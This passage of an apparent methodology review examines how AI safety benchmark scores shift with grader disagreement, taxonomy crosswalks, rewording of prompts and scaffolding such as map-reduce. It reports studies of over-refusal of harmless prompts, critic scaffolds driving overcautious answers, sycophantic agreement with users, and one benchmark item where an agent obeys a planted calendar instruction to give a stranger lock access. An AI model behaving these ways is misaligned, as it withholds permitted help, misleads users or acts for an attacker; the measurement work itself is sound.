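If the team had instead discarded the disputed items, as a simple unanimity filter would, it would probably have lost many of the hardest cases to classify, leaving graders with an easier test. Items with several categories would have been especially likely to be discarded. In the finished benchmark, 35% of the unsafe items have more than one category. In one of them, an agent reads a calendar entry that contains a planted instruction and tries to give a stranger permanent access to the user's smart lock.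 Its final labels are "agent safety", "cyberattack" and "non-violent unethical behavior". If each model had a 90% chance of including each correct category, independently across models and categories, all three models would include a single correct category 73% of the time (0.9³), but three correct categories only 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

Sending the disputes to human adjudicators avoids this loss. But the adjudicators gave each item a final "gold" label, so a hard case looks as definite as an easy one. Reynolds's procedure would have kept some of the hard cases as unresolved.

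Unanimous items carry a different risk, because three models can make the same mistake. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with *SalamahBench*, their benchmark of 8,270 harmful prompts in Arabic. Two language models acted as judges, and a person settled their disagreements. A person then checked whether each prompt could elicit a harmful response, including those the judges had agreed on. A further check covered the category of every prompt that passed.

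GuardZoo's relabelling can't serve as a measurement of taxonomy drift, because the graders changed along with the categories.

### Crosswalks between schemes

An easier way to combine datasets is a crosswalk, a table that assigns each category in one scheme to a category in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru needed one to compare 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French for *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026). They found at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes, ranging from a choice between "offensive" and "not offensive" to hierarchies with twelve kinds of hazard.

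They mapped these labels onto six categories under three rules. A label maps to a category only if the label's written definition fits, regardless of its name. A label that spans two categories goes under both, with a note. For example, one Hausa dataset's "offensive" label covers both hate speech and harassment, so they recorded it under both. A label that fits no category stays outside the scheme. They also kept every original label, so a reader who disagrees with a mapping can redo it.

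Two other benchmarks show why such rules are necessary. Abdelnasser and colleagues mapped their source datasets onto the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Chua, Tan and colleagues (*Lost in Localization*, 2025) built RabakBench, which covers six categories of harm in the languages of Singapore. To test commercial and open safety filters on RabakBench, they mapped each filter's categories onto their own.

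| Original category | Where the crosswalk puts it |
|---|---|
| WildGuardMix: causing material harm through misinformation | SalamahBench: "Others" |
| Arabic safeguard dataset: causing material harm through misinformation | SalamahBench: "Specialized advice" |
| RTP-LX: "Insult" | SalamahBench: "Hate speech" |
| Azure AI Content Safety: "Hate" | RabakBench: "Insults" or "Hate" |
| Qwen3Guard: "Unethical acts" | RabakBench: "Hate", "Insults" and "Misconduct" |
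| Llama Guard: "Privacy" | RabakBench: no counterpart |

In the first two rows, categories with the same name are mapped differently. SalamahBench also leaves specialized advice out of the hazards it evaluates, because automated judges cannot reliably check for the disclaimers that may make such advice acceptable. The third row conflicts with RabakBench's definitions, under which calling somebody stupid is an insult and counts as hate only if it targets a protected group.

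One-to-many mappings also make counts uncertain. Suppose Qwen3Guard labels 30 responses as "unethical acts". The number that contain insults could be anything from 0 to 30. If an evaluator counts each response under all three RabakBench categories, 30 responses produce 90 category labels. Narrowing the range requires reading the responses again. Abdelnasser and colleagues did this for a broad sexual category by asking their judges to divide the prompts among sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation.

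Categories for attack methods need a separate rule. X-Safety, one of SalamahBench's sources, lists role play and goal hijacking alongside harms such as insults, but a role-play prompt could request anything from a phone number to a weapon. SalamahBench therefore puts attack methods under "Others", where ten of X-Safety's 14 categories ended up. This avoids assigning a harm that the original label did not specify. But the benchmark's average across named hazards excludes "Others", so a role-play request for private data would not affect that average unless somebody reclassified it by content.

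### Coding the same cases under both schemes

Health statisticians face the same problem whenever the World Health Organization revises the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and they solve it by coding the same deaths under both revisions. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, which increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño et al., 2001) measured the effect using a large sample of death certificates from 1996, which serve as the fixed responses and had a cause of death coded under each revision.

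The comparability ratio for a cause of death is the number of deaths assigned to it under the new revision divided by the number assigned to it under the old one. If a category originally has n cases, loses o of them and gains i from elsewhere, the ratio is (n − o + i) / n, or 1 + (i − o) / n.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's page *Comparability ratio* lists ratios from 0.6974 to 1.5812 for different causes of death. Influenza and pneumonia have the lowest, so 1,000 deaths under the old revision correspond to about 697 under the new one. Anderson and colleagues trace the fall in deaths assigned to pneumonia to a rule for choosing the underlying cause. Coders assign each death to the condition that began the chain of events, and the new revision treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions. If a certificate lists both a stroke and pneumonia, the stroke is now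 more likely to count as the cause. ATBench's annotators also choose one label from a chain of causes, so a new rule for choosing the "dominant" behaviour could change its category counts even if every definition stayed the same.

Other ratios reflect changes in a category's contents. "Falls" kept its name but has a ratio of 0.8409. The National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction* suggests this is probably because the old category included fractures of unspecified cause and the new one does not. Septicemia gained deaths, partly because it now includes septic shock. In an example from the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table*, the state recorded 376 septicemia deaths in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio of 1.19 gives 379. Without the adjustment, the 1998 count would be about 318, and deaths would seem to have risen by 18%.

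The ratio measures only net change, so it can equal 1 even when many cases change category. In a hypothetical example, a revision of a safety codebook moves phishing messages from "privacy" to "fraud" and the sale of stolen card numbers from "fraud" to "privacy". The same graders label 200 stored responses under both versions.

| | New: privacy | New: fraud | New: no violation | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
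| Old: privacy | 25 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Old: fraud | 15 | 35 | 0 | 50 |
| Old: no violation | 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| New total | 40 | 50 | 110 | 200 |

Taxonomy drift is 15%, because 30 of the 200 responses changed category, even though every comparability ratio is exactly 1. Of the 40 responses originally in the privacy category, 15 moved to other categories.

These swaps matter for comparisons between models. Suppose two models supplied 100 responses each, and each had 20 privacy violations under the old codebook. Suppose also that all 15 phishing messages came from the first model and all 15 card sales from the second. Under the new codebook, the first model has 5 privacy violations and the second has 35. The ratio of new to old violations is 0.25 for the first model and 1.75 for the second, but the pooled ratio is 1, so multiplying each old score by the pooled ratio would leave the models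 tied.

A ratio other than 1 still gives a minimum for how many cases moved. At 0.84, at least 16% of the old cases must have left the category. The full table of old and new labels shows any further movement and where the cases went.

### Is disagreement error or information?

Double coding gives a clear answer only if graders can agree on a label under each scheme. When they can't, some researchers treat the disagreement as error to remove, while others treat it as information about the item or the category.

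Disagreement between annotators may well be error, because annotators get tired, misread rules and miss context. A benchmark needs labels that another person could reproduce, and Onuoha and colleagues therefore rate a dataset's annotation as weaker if its agreement is unreported or falls below conventional thresholds. The kappas in their audit range from 0.75 for Hausa posts in AfriHate to 0.13 for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, where one annotator's label poorly predicts another's.

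But a low kappa does not show what caused it. XTREMESPEECH recruited local fact-checkers because outside annotators often differ from the communities that hateful speech affects. The fact-checkers had to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, and well-informed people might draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Rare labels may also have lowered kappa.

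If disagreement is mostly error, it should shrink when annotators receive more context or training, and annotators should often contradict their own earlier labels. If it is mostly information, annotators should repeat their own choices and continue to differ from one another at particular category boundaries. The ATBench results fit the second pattern somewhat better, because disagreement was concentrated in failure mode, where Li and colleagues describe some category boundaries as close. Having the same three people label the same items again would be a stronger test.

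Some of that disagreement may also come from allowing only one label. Annotators could first mark every failure mode that applies and then choose the dominant one. If they agreed on the first step but not the second, they would be disagreeing about emphasis, not about what the agent did.

Forcing ambiguous cases into two categories can hide differences between models, as results from SalamahBench show. Qwen3Guard, a language model that classifies text by safety, has a "controversial" label for responses whose harmfulness depends on context. Abdelnasser and colleagues used it to grade the answers of two models, Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R, to the same 8,270 prompts. If "controversial" counts as unsafe, both models have an unsafe rate of 5.6%. If it doesn't, the rates are 2.9% for Fanar 1 and 4.1% for Falcon H1R, a difference that an evaluator who saw only the stricter rate would have missed. Nearly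 half of Fanar 1's flagged responses were only "controversial", compared with about a quarter of Falcon H1R's. These labels come from a single model, however, and people might not find the same responses ambiguous.

Chua and colleagues tested LLM judges against the level of agreement that people reach with each other. Six people fluent in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, labelled 50 examples. The team left out one person at a time and checked whether a language model agreed with the remaining five at least as well as that person did. For the benchmark, they took the majority vote of three language models on each category, so a label with two votes looks the same as one with three. Publishing the votes with the final labels would let other researchers check whether a result depends on examples where the models disagreed.

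## Experiments that reword the test item

Relabelling studies keep the model's answers fixed, so they can't show whether the model would answer differently if a user asked for the same thing in other words. Most benchmarks contain one wording of each request. If another wording would have put the response in a different category, the score depends partly on the designers' choice of wording.

### How a paraphrase experiment works

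Researchers begin by producing variants of each item. In the gardening-club example, "Could you give me Maria's phone number? I need to return her watering can" might become "I've still got Maria's watering can. What's her number?" The variants can come from people, a language model or translation software.

The researchers then check that each variant is a request for the same thing and should get the same label. "How can I reach Maria?" fails because an email address would answer it. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend first to a living subject, such as a dog in the rain, or to an object at risk, such as a painting. Its paraphrases had to keep the task's meaning and constraints and read as natural English. They also had to change the wording substantially, since a model could look stable if a variant only moved a comma.

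Next, the researchers run the model on the original and the variants with the same settings, wrapper and grader. They count label changes from "no violation" to "violation" and the reverse. Finally, they rerun the original wording to calculate the excess flip rate.

### Eight flips each way

Suppose a privacy category has 100 items, and the labels come out as follows.

| | Paraphrase: violation | Paraphrase: no violation | Total |
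|---|---|---|---|
| Original: violation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Original: no violation | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The violation rate is 20% with either wording, although 16 labels changed, eight in each direction. A developer who repaired only the 20 original failures would miss the eight that appear only with the new wording. Because the changes are evenly split, McNemar's test finds no evidence that the violation rate changed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* likewise reports no reliable shift in four models on 262 matched prompts, but that result doesn't show how many individual answers changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

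If rerunning the original wording changes six labels, the excess flip rate is 16% minus 6%, or 10 percentage points. If the two counts are independent, the interval is about 1 to 19 points.

Rerunning only the original item can give a misleading estimate of the effect of rewording. Let p be the probability that the original wording produces a violation, and q the probability for the paraphrase. Two independent runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the original disagrees with the paraphrase with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is 0.3 and q is 0, these probabilities are 0.42 and 0.30. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.12, even though the paraphrase eliminated the violations. Rerunning the paraphrase too, and subtracting the average of the two rerun disagreement rates, corrects this. The difference is then (p − q)², which is zero only if both wordings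 are equally likely to produce a violation. In this example, it is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09.

### Repeating the same wording

The size of the rerun baseline depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models, with five runs at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

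| Model | Prompts with a label change in five runs, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Labels can change when the same prompt is rerun, even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which can vary with the other prompts in the batch. A tiny difference can change one token, after which the rest of the answer diverges. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped when identical prompts were rerun at temperature 0, with nearly equal numbers flipping in each direction.

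The judge caused some of the changes in Larsen's experiment. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0, but the judge labeled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 prompts.

The three-way scale also contributed to these changes. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of prompts had at least one change. Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced this to 11.4%, so for many prompts the only disagreement was over whether an answer was a refusal or partial compliance.

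One run is often enough at temperature 0, where a single label from Llama matched the majority label from five runs for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, the match rate was 90.3%, so a benchmark that samples once would give about one item in ten a label that differs from the majority.

### Problems with known answers

Paraphrases of mathematics problems are easier to validate, because they must have the same answer as the original. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and reworded them in four ways. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

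| Kind of rewording | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Wording and style | Making the question more polite |
| Referential | How the text names things | "The second book" becomes "the next book" |
| Pragmatic | Tone and context | Setting the problem in an artist's studio |
| Structural | Organisation | Splitting the problem into smaller questions |

One language model wrote the variants, and another discarded any that would change the answer for a reader who hadn't seen the original. For example, "30 minutes" could become "half an hour", but "8 days" could not become "72 hours". About 20 variants per problem remained. Eight models answered each wording once at temperature 0, and an LLM judge marked the answers.

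Thakur and colleagues use "drift" to mean a change in whether a model answers correctly when a problem is reworded, which is unrelated to taxonomy drift. Positive drift is the share of all problems that a model gets wrong in the original wording but right in at least one variant, and negative drift is the share it gets right in the original but wrong in at least one variant. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, with positive drift of 5.8% and negative drift of 55.2%. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these two figures averaged 74.7 percentage points.

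The gap is so large partly because a problem counts as flipped if any one of about 20 variants changes its mark. Testing a single randomly chosen variant would have revealed only 30% of the problems that flipped at all, and testing five would have revealed 74%. Chance flips also accumulate across variants. If every rerun had an independent 2% chance of changing a problem's mark, 20 reruns would change it at least once for 33% of problems. Thakur and colleagues did not rerun the original wordings, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to chance.

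Chance can't explain all of these changes, however. Splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9% of correct answers into wrong ones, while adding whitespace did so for 11.7%. Chance should affect both tests about equally, so it probably accounts for no more than 11.7%.

Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the rest. One original problem gives the thicknesses of four books. Thakur and colleagues print only part of the split version, and that part asks for the thicknesses without stating them. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the full version also omits the thicknesses, Phi-4 was right and the validator should have discarded the variant. No human checked the validator's decisions. Replacing the models that wrote, validated and marked the variants reduced average negative drift from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%.

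Researchers studying safety labels can reuse the two-way count and the practice of testing several variants, but not the percentages, because solving a problem is a different behaviour from deciding whether to refuse. No calculation can prove that two requests deserve the same label, so a person has to judge whether, for example, "I need to return her watering can" and "I need to go round to her house" justify giving out the same number.

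The effect of the starting score does carry over to safety benchmarks. Phi-4 had many correct answers that could become wrong and few wrong ones that could become correct. Similarly, a model that violates a policy on 5 of 100 items has 95 labels that can get worse and five that can improve. Counting only the labels that get worse would make its original score look much too optimistic, even if rewording also removed some of its failures.

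### Harmful and ambiguous requests

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, applied the design to 370 harmful requests and five models. Each request had an original wording and four other forms: an English paraphrase, an indirect or hypothetical question, and two versions partly or wholly in Chinese. They used Claude to judge whether each response contained useful harmful content, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 185 responses (kappa 0.86).

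The English paraphrase changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than two percentage points for four of the models and lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 13.8%. Answers to individual requests were less stable. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

To measure how often labels changed by chance, Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on two of the models, matching the number of forms in the main test. None of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in their text. Larsen's much higher baseline at temperature 0 may reflect smaller models, a third label and a noisier judge. A team therefore can't use a baseline from another experiment.

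Rewording also produced unnecessary refusals. Of 250 harmless prompts that look risky, 6% to 18% got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another form.

Claude rated 91.9% of the paraphrases as preserving the harmful intent, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions, so some answers that seemed safer were responses to milder requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, excluding the rewordings that changed the intent reduced the share of requests with any unsafe answer from 27.8% to 25.9%, so altered requests explain little of that model's instability. But Claude judged both the intent and the answers, so its mistakes on the two may be related.

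Rewording should change the outcome more often for requests near the boundary of a category. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote benign, malicious and ambiguous versions of 115 tasks, then four paraphrases of each ambiguous version. On average across 20 models, the answers to all five ambiguous wordings (the original and its paraphrases) were safe in 53% of cases, unsafe in 21% and mixed in 25%.

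Many of these models ran at their default temperature, and Uppaal and colleagues did not rerun any wording, so some of the mixed results would have occurred without paraphrasing. Four people checked the intent of the three main versions but were not asked about the paraphrases. The grader was also least reliable on the ambiguous requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, it scored responses to them 0.71 points lower than people did, compared with 0.08 points lower for benign and malicious requests.

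### Measuring inconsistent refusals

A flip rate counts contradictory decisions but does not measure how much the conflicting prompts differ. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, proposed three measures that take this difference into account. Their dataset, ParaGuard, contains five variants of each of 2,000 prompts from existing benchmarks of needless refusal.

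Software kept a variant if it met three conditions. The similarity between its embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) and the original's had to be at least 0.60, its character overlap with the original had to be at most 0.90, and its automated risk score had to be between 0.30 and 0.70. These filters are easy to run, but a similarity of 0.60 does not establish that two prompts make the same request.

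Anonto and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't". For each refused prompt r, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings and gave each accepted prompt a a confusion score:

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity contrast compares how predictable the model finds each whole prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. If CI(r) is the average score over the five accepted prompts and R is the set of refused prompts, the three measures are:

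- **Confusion Index:** the mean of CI(r) over R.
- **Confusion Rate:** the share of prompts in R for which CI(r) is at least 0.75.
- **Confusion Depth:** the standard deviation of CI(r) over R.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
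| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often, but Mistral's Confusion Rate is about a hundred times higher. Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusal rates hide large differences in consistency. But the size of this difference depends heavily on the 0.75 threshold. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 0.65 would give rates of about 99% for Mistral and 72% for Qwen.

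A more basic problem is that the confusion score rises as the two prompts become less alike. If a model accepted a prompt and later refused the identical prompt, all three components would be zero, so the clearest contradiction would get the lowest score. The method also finds five neighbours for every refused prompt, even if none is a true paraphrase. The share of paraphrase groups that contain both an acceptance and a refusal measures inconsistency directly and is easier to interpret.

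### Differences between harm categories

There is much less evidence about which harm categories are most sensitive to rewording. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) covers 44 categories and 20 linguistic changes, but it reports only how each change affects the overall compliance rate. That rate hides differences between categories, and it doesn't move when equal numbers of responses switch from refusal to compliance and from compliance to refusal. Zhou and colleagues also combine their four types of harm. Uppaal and colleagues have 115 tasks in seven areas, or about 16 per area. If one model had mixed results on 25% of the tasks in one area, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 49%.

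Larsen's reruns offer indirect evidence. A prompt counted as unstable if its most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of 20 runs. 89% of 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking prompts, 20% of 30 misinformation prompts and none of 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by searching for keywords. These percentages imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the most Larsen reports for any model is 125, so the groups may overlap and the exact percentages are doubtful.

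Still, copyright stands out by a wide margin. One request for copyrighted material produced two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones. The model may have varied how much text it reproduced, or the judge may have lacked a clear rule for how much text counts as a partial answer.

### Finding the cause of a flip

If graders label a response "violation" for one wording of the request about Maria and "no violation" for another, the model's behaviour may be unstable, the paraphrase may have changed the request, or the category may be too unclear to apply consistently. Reynolds separates the question of which change altered a response from the question of who was entitled to direct the model's action, and a changed label is relevant only to the first question.

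To check whether a paraphrase changed the request, people who have not seen the responses should decide which answer each wording calls for under the codebook. They need to review every pair, because reviewing only the pairs whose label flipped would miss faulty paraphrases that left the label unchanged.

If both wordings call for the same answer, several graders can label the two stored responses without knowing which wording produced each one. If they agree that one response gives out the number and the other doesn't, the model's behaviour changed. If they disagree, or give different labels to responses that do the same thing, the problem is in the grading or the category. An adjudicator can then determine whether a grader made a mistake or the codebook doesn't settle the case.

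*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) isolates the grading step by paraphrasing the response and counting how often a safety classifier changes its label. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tests the same step by rewording the grader's instructions.

Reruns of both wordings then separate chance variation from a consistent response to the wording.

| Explanation | Rerunning each wording | Blind review of the requests | Independent grading of stored responses |
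|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour varies by chance | Labels change | Both call for the same answer | Graders agree that the responses differ |
| Behaviour depends on wording | Labels mostly repeat | Both call for the same answer | Graders agree that the responses differ |
| The paraphrase changed the request | Labels mostly repeat | They call for different answers | Graders agree about each response |
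| The category is unstable | Labels may change or repeat | Both call for the same answer, or reviewers disagree | Graders disagree, or label equivalent responses differently |

In the example with 16 flips, suppose reviewers find that the two wordings make different requests in three of the flipped pairs, and graders cannot agree about the responses in four others. That leaves nine flips that count as changes in behaviour. Reruns alone produced six flips, so the evidence that wording affects the model is much weaker than it first appeared. Some of those six may also be grading disputes, so subtracting all of them from the nine could remove too many. Graders would have to review the rerun responses before calculating the excess.

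## Experiments that change the wrapper or answer format

A request for Maria's phone number may go directly to a model, or to a product that splits the request into steps, sends each step to a separate copy of the model and assembles a reply. Most safety benchmarks test the model directly. If the surrounding software changes the answers, a privacy score from direct calls may not apply to the product. Wrapper experiments test this by keeping the wording of every item the same and changing what surrounds it.

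*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments. Gringras published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in October, excluding about 2,000 answers from the wrong version of a model, along with other records. The revised analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

### Three scaffolds and a direct call

A scaffold is software that completes a task by calling a model several times or giving it tools. Gringras presented the same items in four ways to six models (Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2).

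| Configuration | What happens to each item |
|---|---|
| Direct call | The model reads the item and answers |
| ReAct | The model reasons, may use a simple tool such as a calculator, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds |
| Critic | The model drafts an answer, a second copy checks it for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may revise it once |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the item into sub-questions, "worker" calls answer one each, and a final call combines their answers |

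The items came in four sets. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people in short passages. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In the sycophancy items, a user expresses an opinion, and the safe answer does not agree with it. The fourth set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes 375 harmless prompts that a model should answer with 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. An LLM judge graded this set. The other three are multiple-choice, so a program could extract the chosen letter.

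Before collecting data, Gringras decided that a change of less than two percentage points in either direction would be too small to matter. A scaffold counts as meeting this standard only if the whole 90% interval for its effect lies between −2 and +2. This test is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen simply because a study is small.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, and both intervals fell inside the margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more unsafe answer for every 14 items. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the evaluation software, but the drop was still 5.6 points when its results were excluded.

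### What the averages hide

The pooled rate combines results for four different meanings of "safe", and the scaffolds affected those results differently. The benchmark rows below include only items that a model answered in both configurations, so their values differ slightly from the changes in the raw rates.

| Change from direct call, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
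| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four, pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic looks harmless on average because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets its loss on BBQ. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark pass the two-point test on their own.

The drop in BBQ accuracy under the critic probably reflects needless "unknown" answers, although a lower score usually suggests more stereotyping. Some BBQ passages leave the question open, so the right answer is "unknown", while others identify the person. The critic raised accuracy on the open passages from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the others from 84.9% to 67.9%. A follow-up experiment suggests that the models became too cautious. Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied how forcefully the instructions told the model to look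 for bias. The most forceful version lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, and raised the share of "unknown" answers to passages that identified the person from 9.4% to 31.6%. The mildest version changed no model's accuracy by more than four points.

The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench under map-reduce also includes both better and worse behavior. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless prompts (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). Because three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, a model that refuses fewer prompts of both kinds will tend to score higher.

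On sycophancy, the average conceals large movements in opposite directions. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
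| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Opus leads Llama by 38 points with direct calls but by only 2.4 points under map-reduce, where GPT-5.2 overtakes it. Somebody who chose Opus for its direct score and then used it in a map-reduce product would lose most of its advantage over Llama.

One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeat the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's sub-questions did this for about half of the items, and Opus resisted the user on 18.7% of those items, compared with 46.0% of the rest. But models may already be most inclined to agree with the user on the items whose sub-questions repeat these views, so this doesn't establish a cause.

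Agent benchmarks that measure task success show similar interactions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) fits a regression to results on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. One scaffold has a coefficient of +1.29 for the baseline model but −0.84 (1.29 minus 2.13) for Claude Haiku, so it helps one model and hurts the other. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet under one scaffold and came last under another. However, each combination had only 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks.

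### Workers that never see the options

Suppose the gardening-club item is multiple-choice, and the model must choose between (A) giving the user Maria's number, (B) refusing and (C) suggesting that the user ask the club secretary. Under map-reduce, the first call might produce two sub-questions: "What information does the list contain?" and "What are the privacy risks of sharing a phone number?" The worker call that answers the second question doesn't receive the detail about the watering can or the three options, so it writes about privacy risks. The final call receives the original item along with a page of reasons to refuse.

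Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the items had answer options when they reached the first call, but the options appeared in only eight of the 423 worker calls.

He then put the options back. For 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, each worker received the answer options along with its sub-question.

| Model | Safe answers of 200: direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
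|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. The percentages for individual models are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery. In February, Gringras attributed 40–89% of the loss to the change of format and 11–60% to "genuine alignment effects". The revision drops this split because the experiment doesn't show what caused the remaining loss.

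Two further comparisons support the explanation. When models reasoned at length in a single call that kept the options, their accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same items, map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning does not explain the loss. Gringras also tried a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, in which the workers do see the original question. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that chain and 28 with Gringras's own.

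A small part of the loss comes from a scoring rule. Gringras counted a response as unsafe if the program could not find an answer letter in it, which happened with 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses under map-reduce. Excluding these responses reduces Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

The 19-point fall on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that the models became less truthful, because in most calls they were answering a different question from the one in the benchmark. Anyone who deploys this map-reduce scaffold should still expect more wrong answers to questions like TruthfulQA's.

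### The same question with and without options

Gringras tested the answer format because of the missing options. He gave five of the models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The last two rows are controls that do not measure safety: factual questions about AI, and MMLU.

| Items | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
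| Sycophancy (70) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (30) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (60) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (10) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (50) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format can also change which model scores best. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% when the questions are multiple-choice, but Opus leads by 75.0% to 60.0% when they are open-ended. The multiple-choice version lists the agreeable answer as an option, which may make models more likely to choose it.

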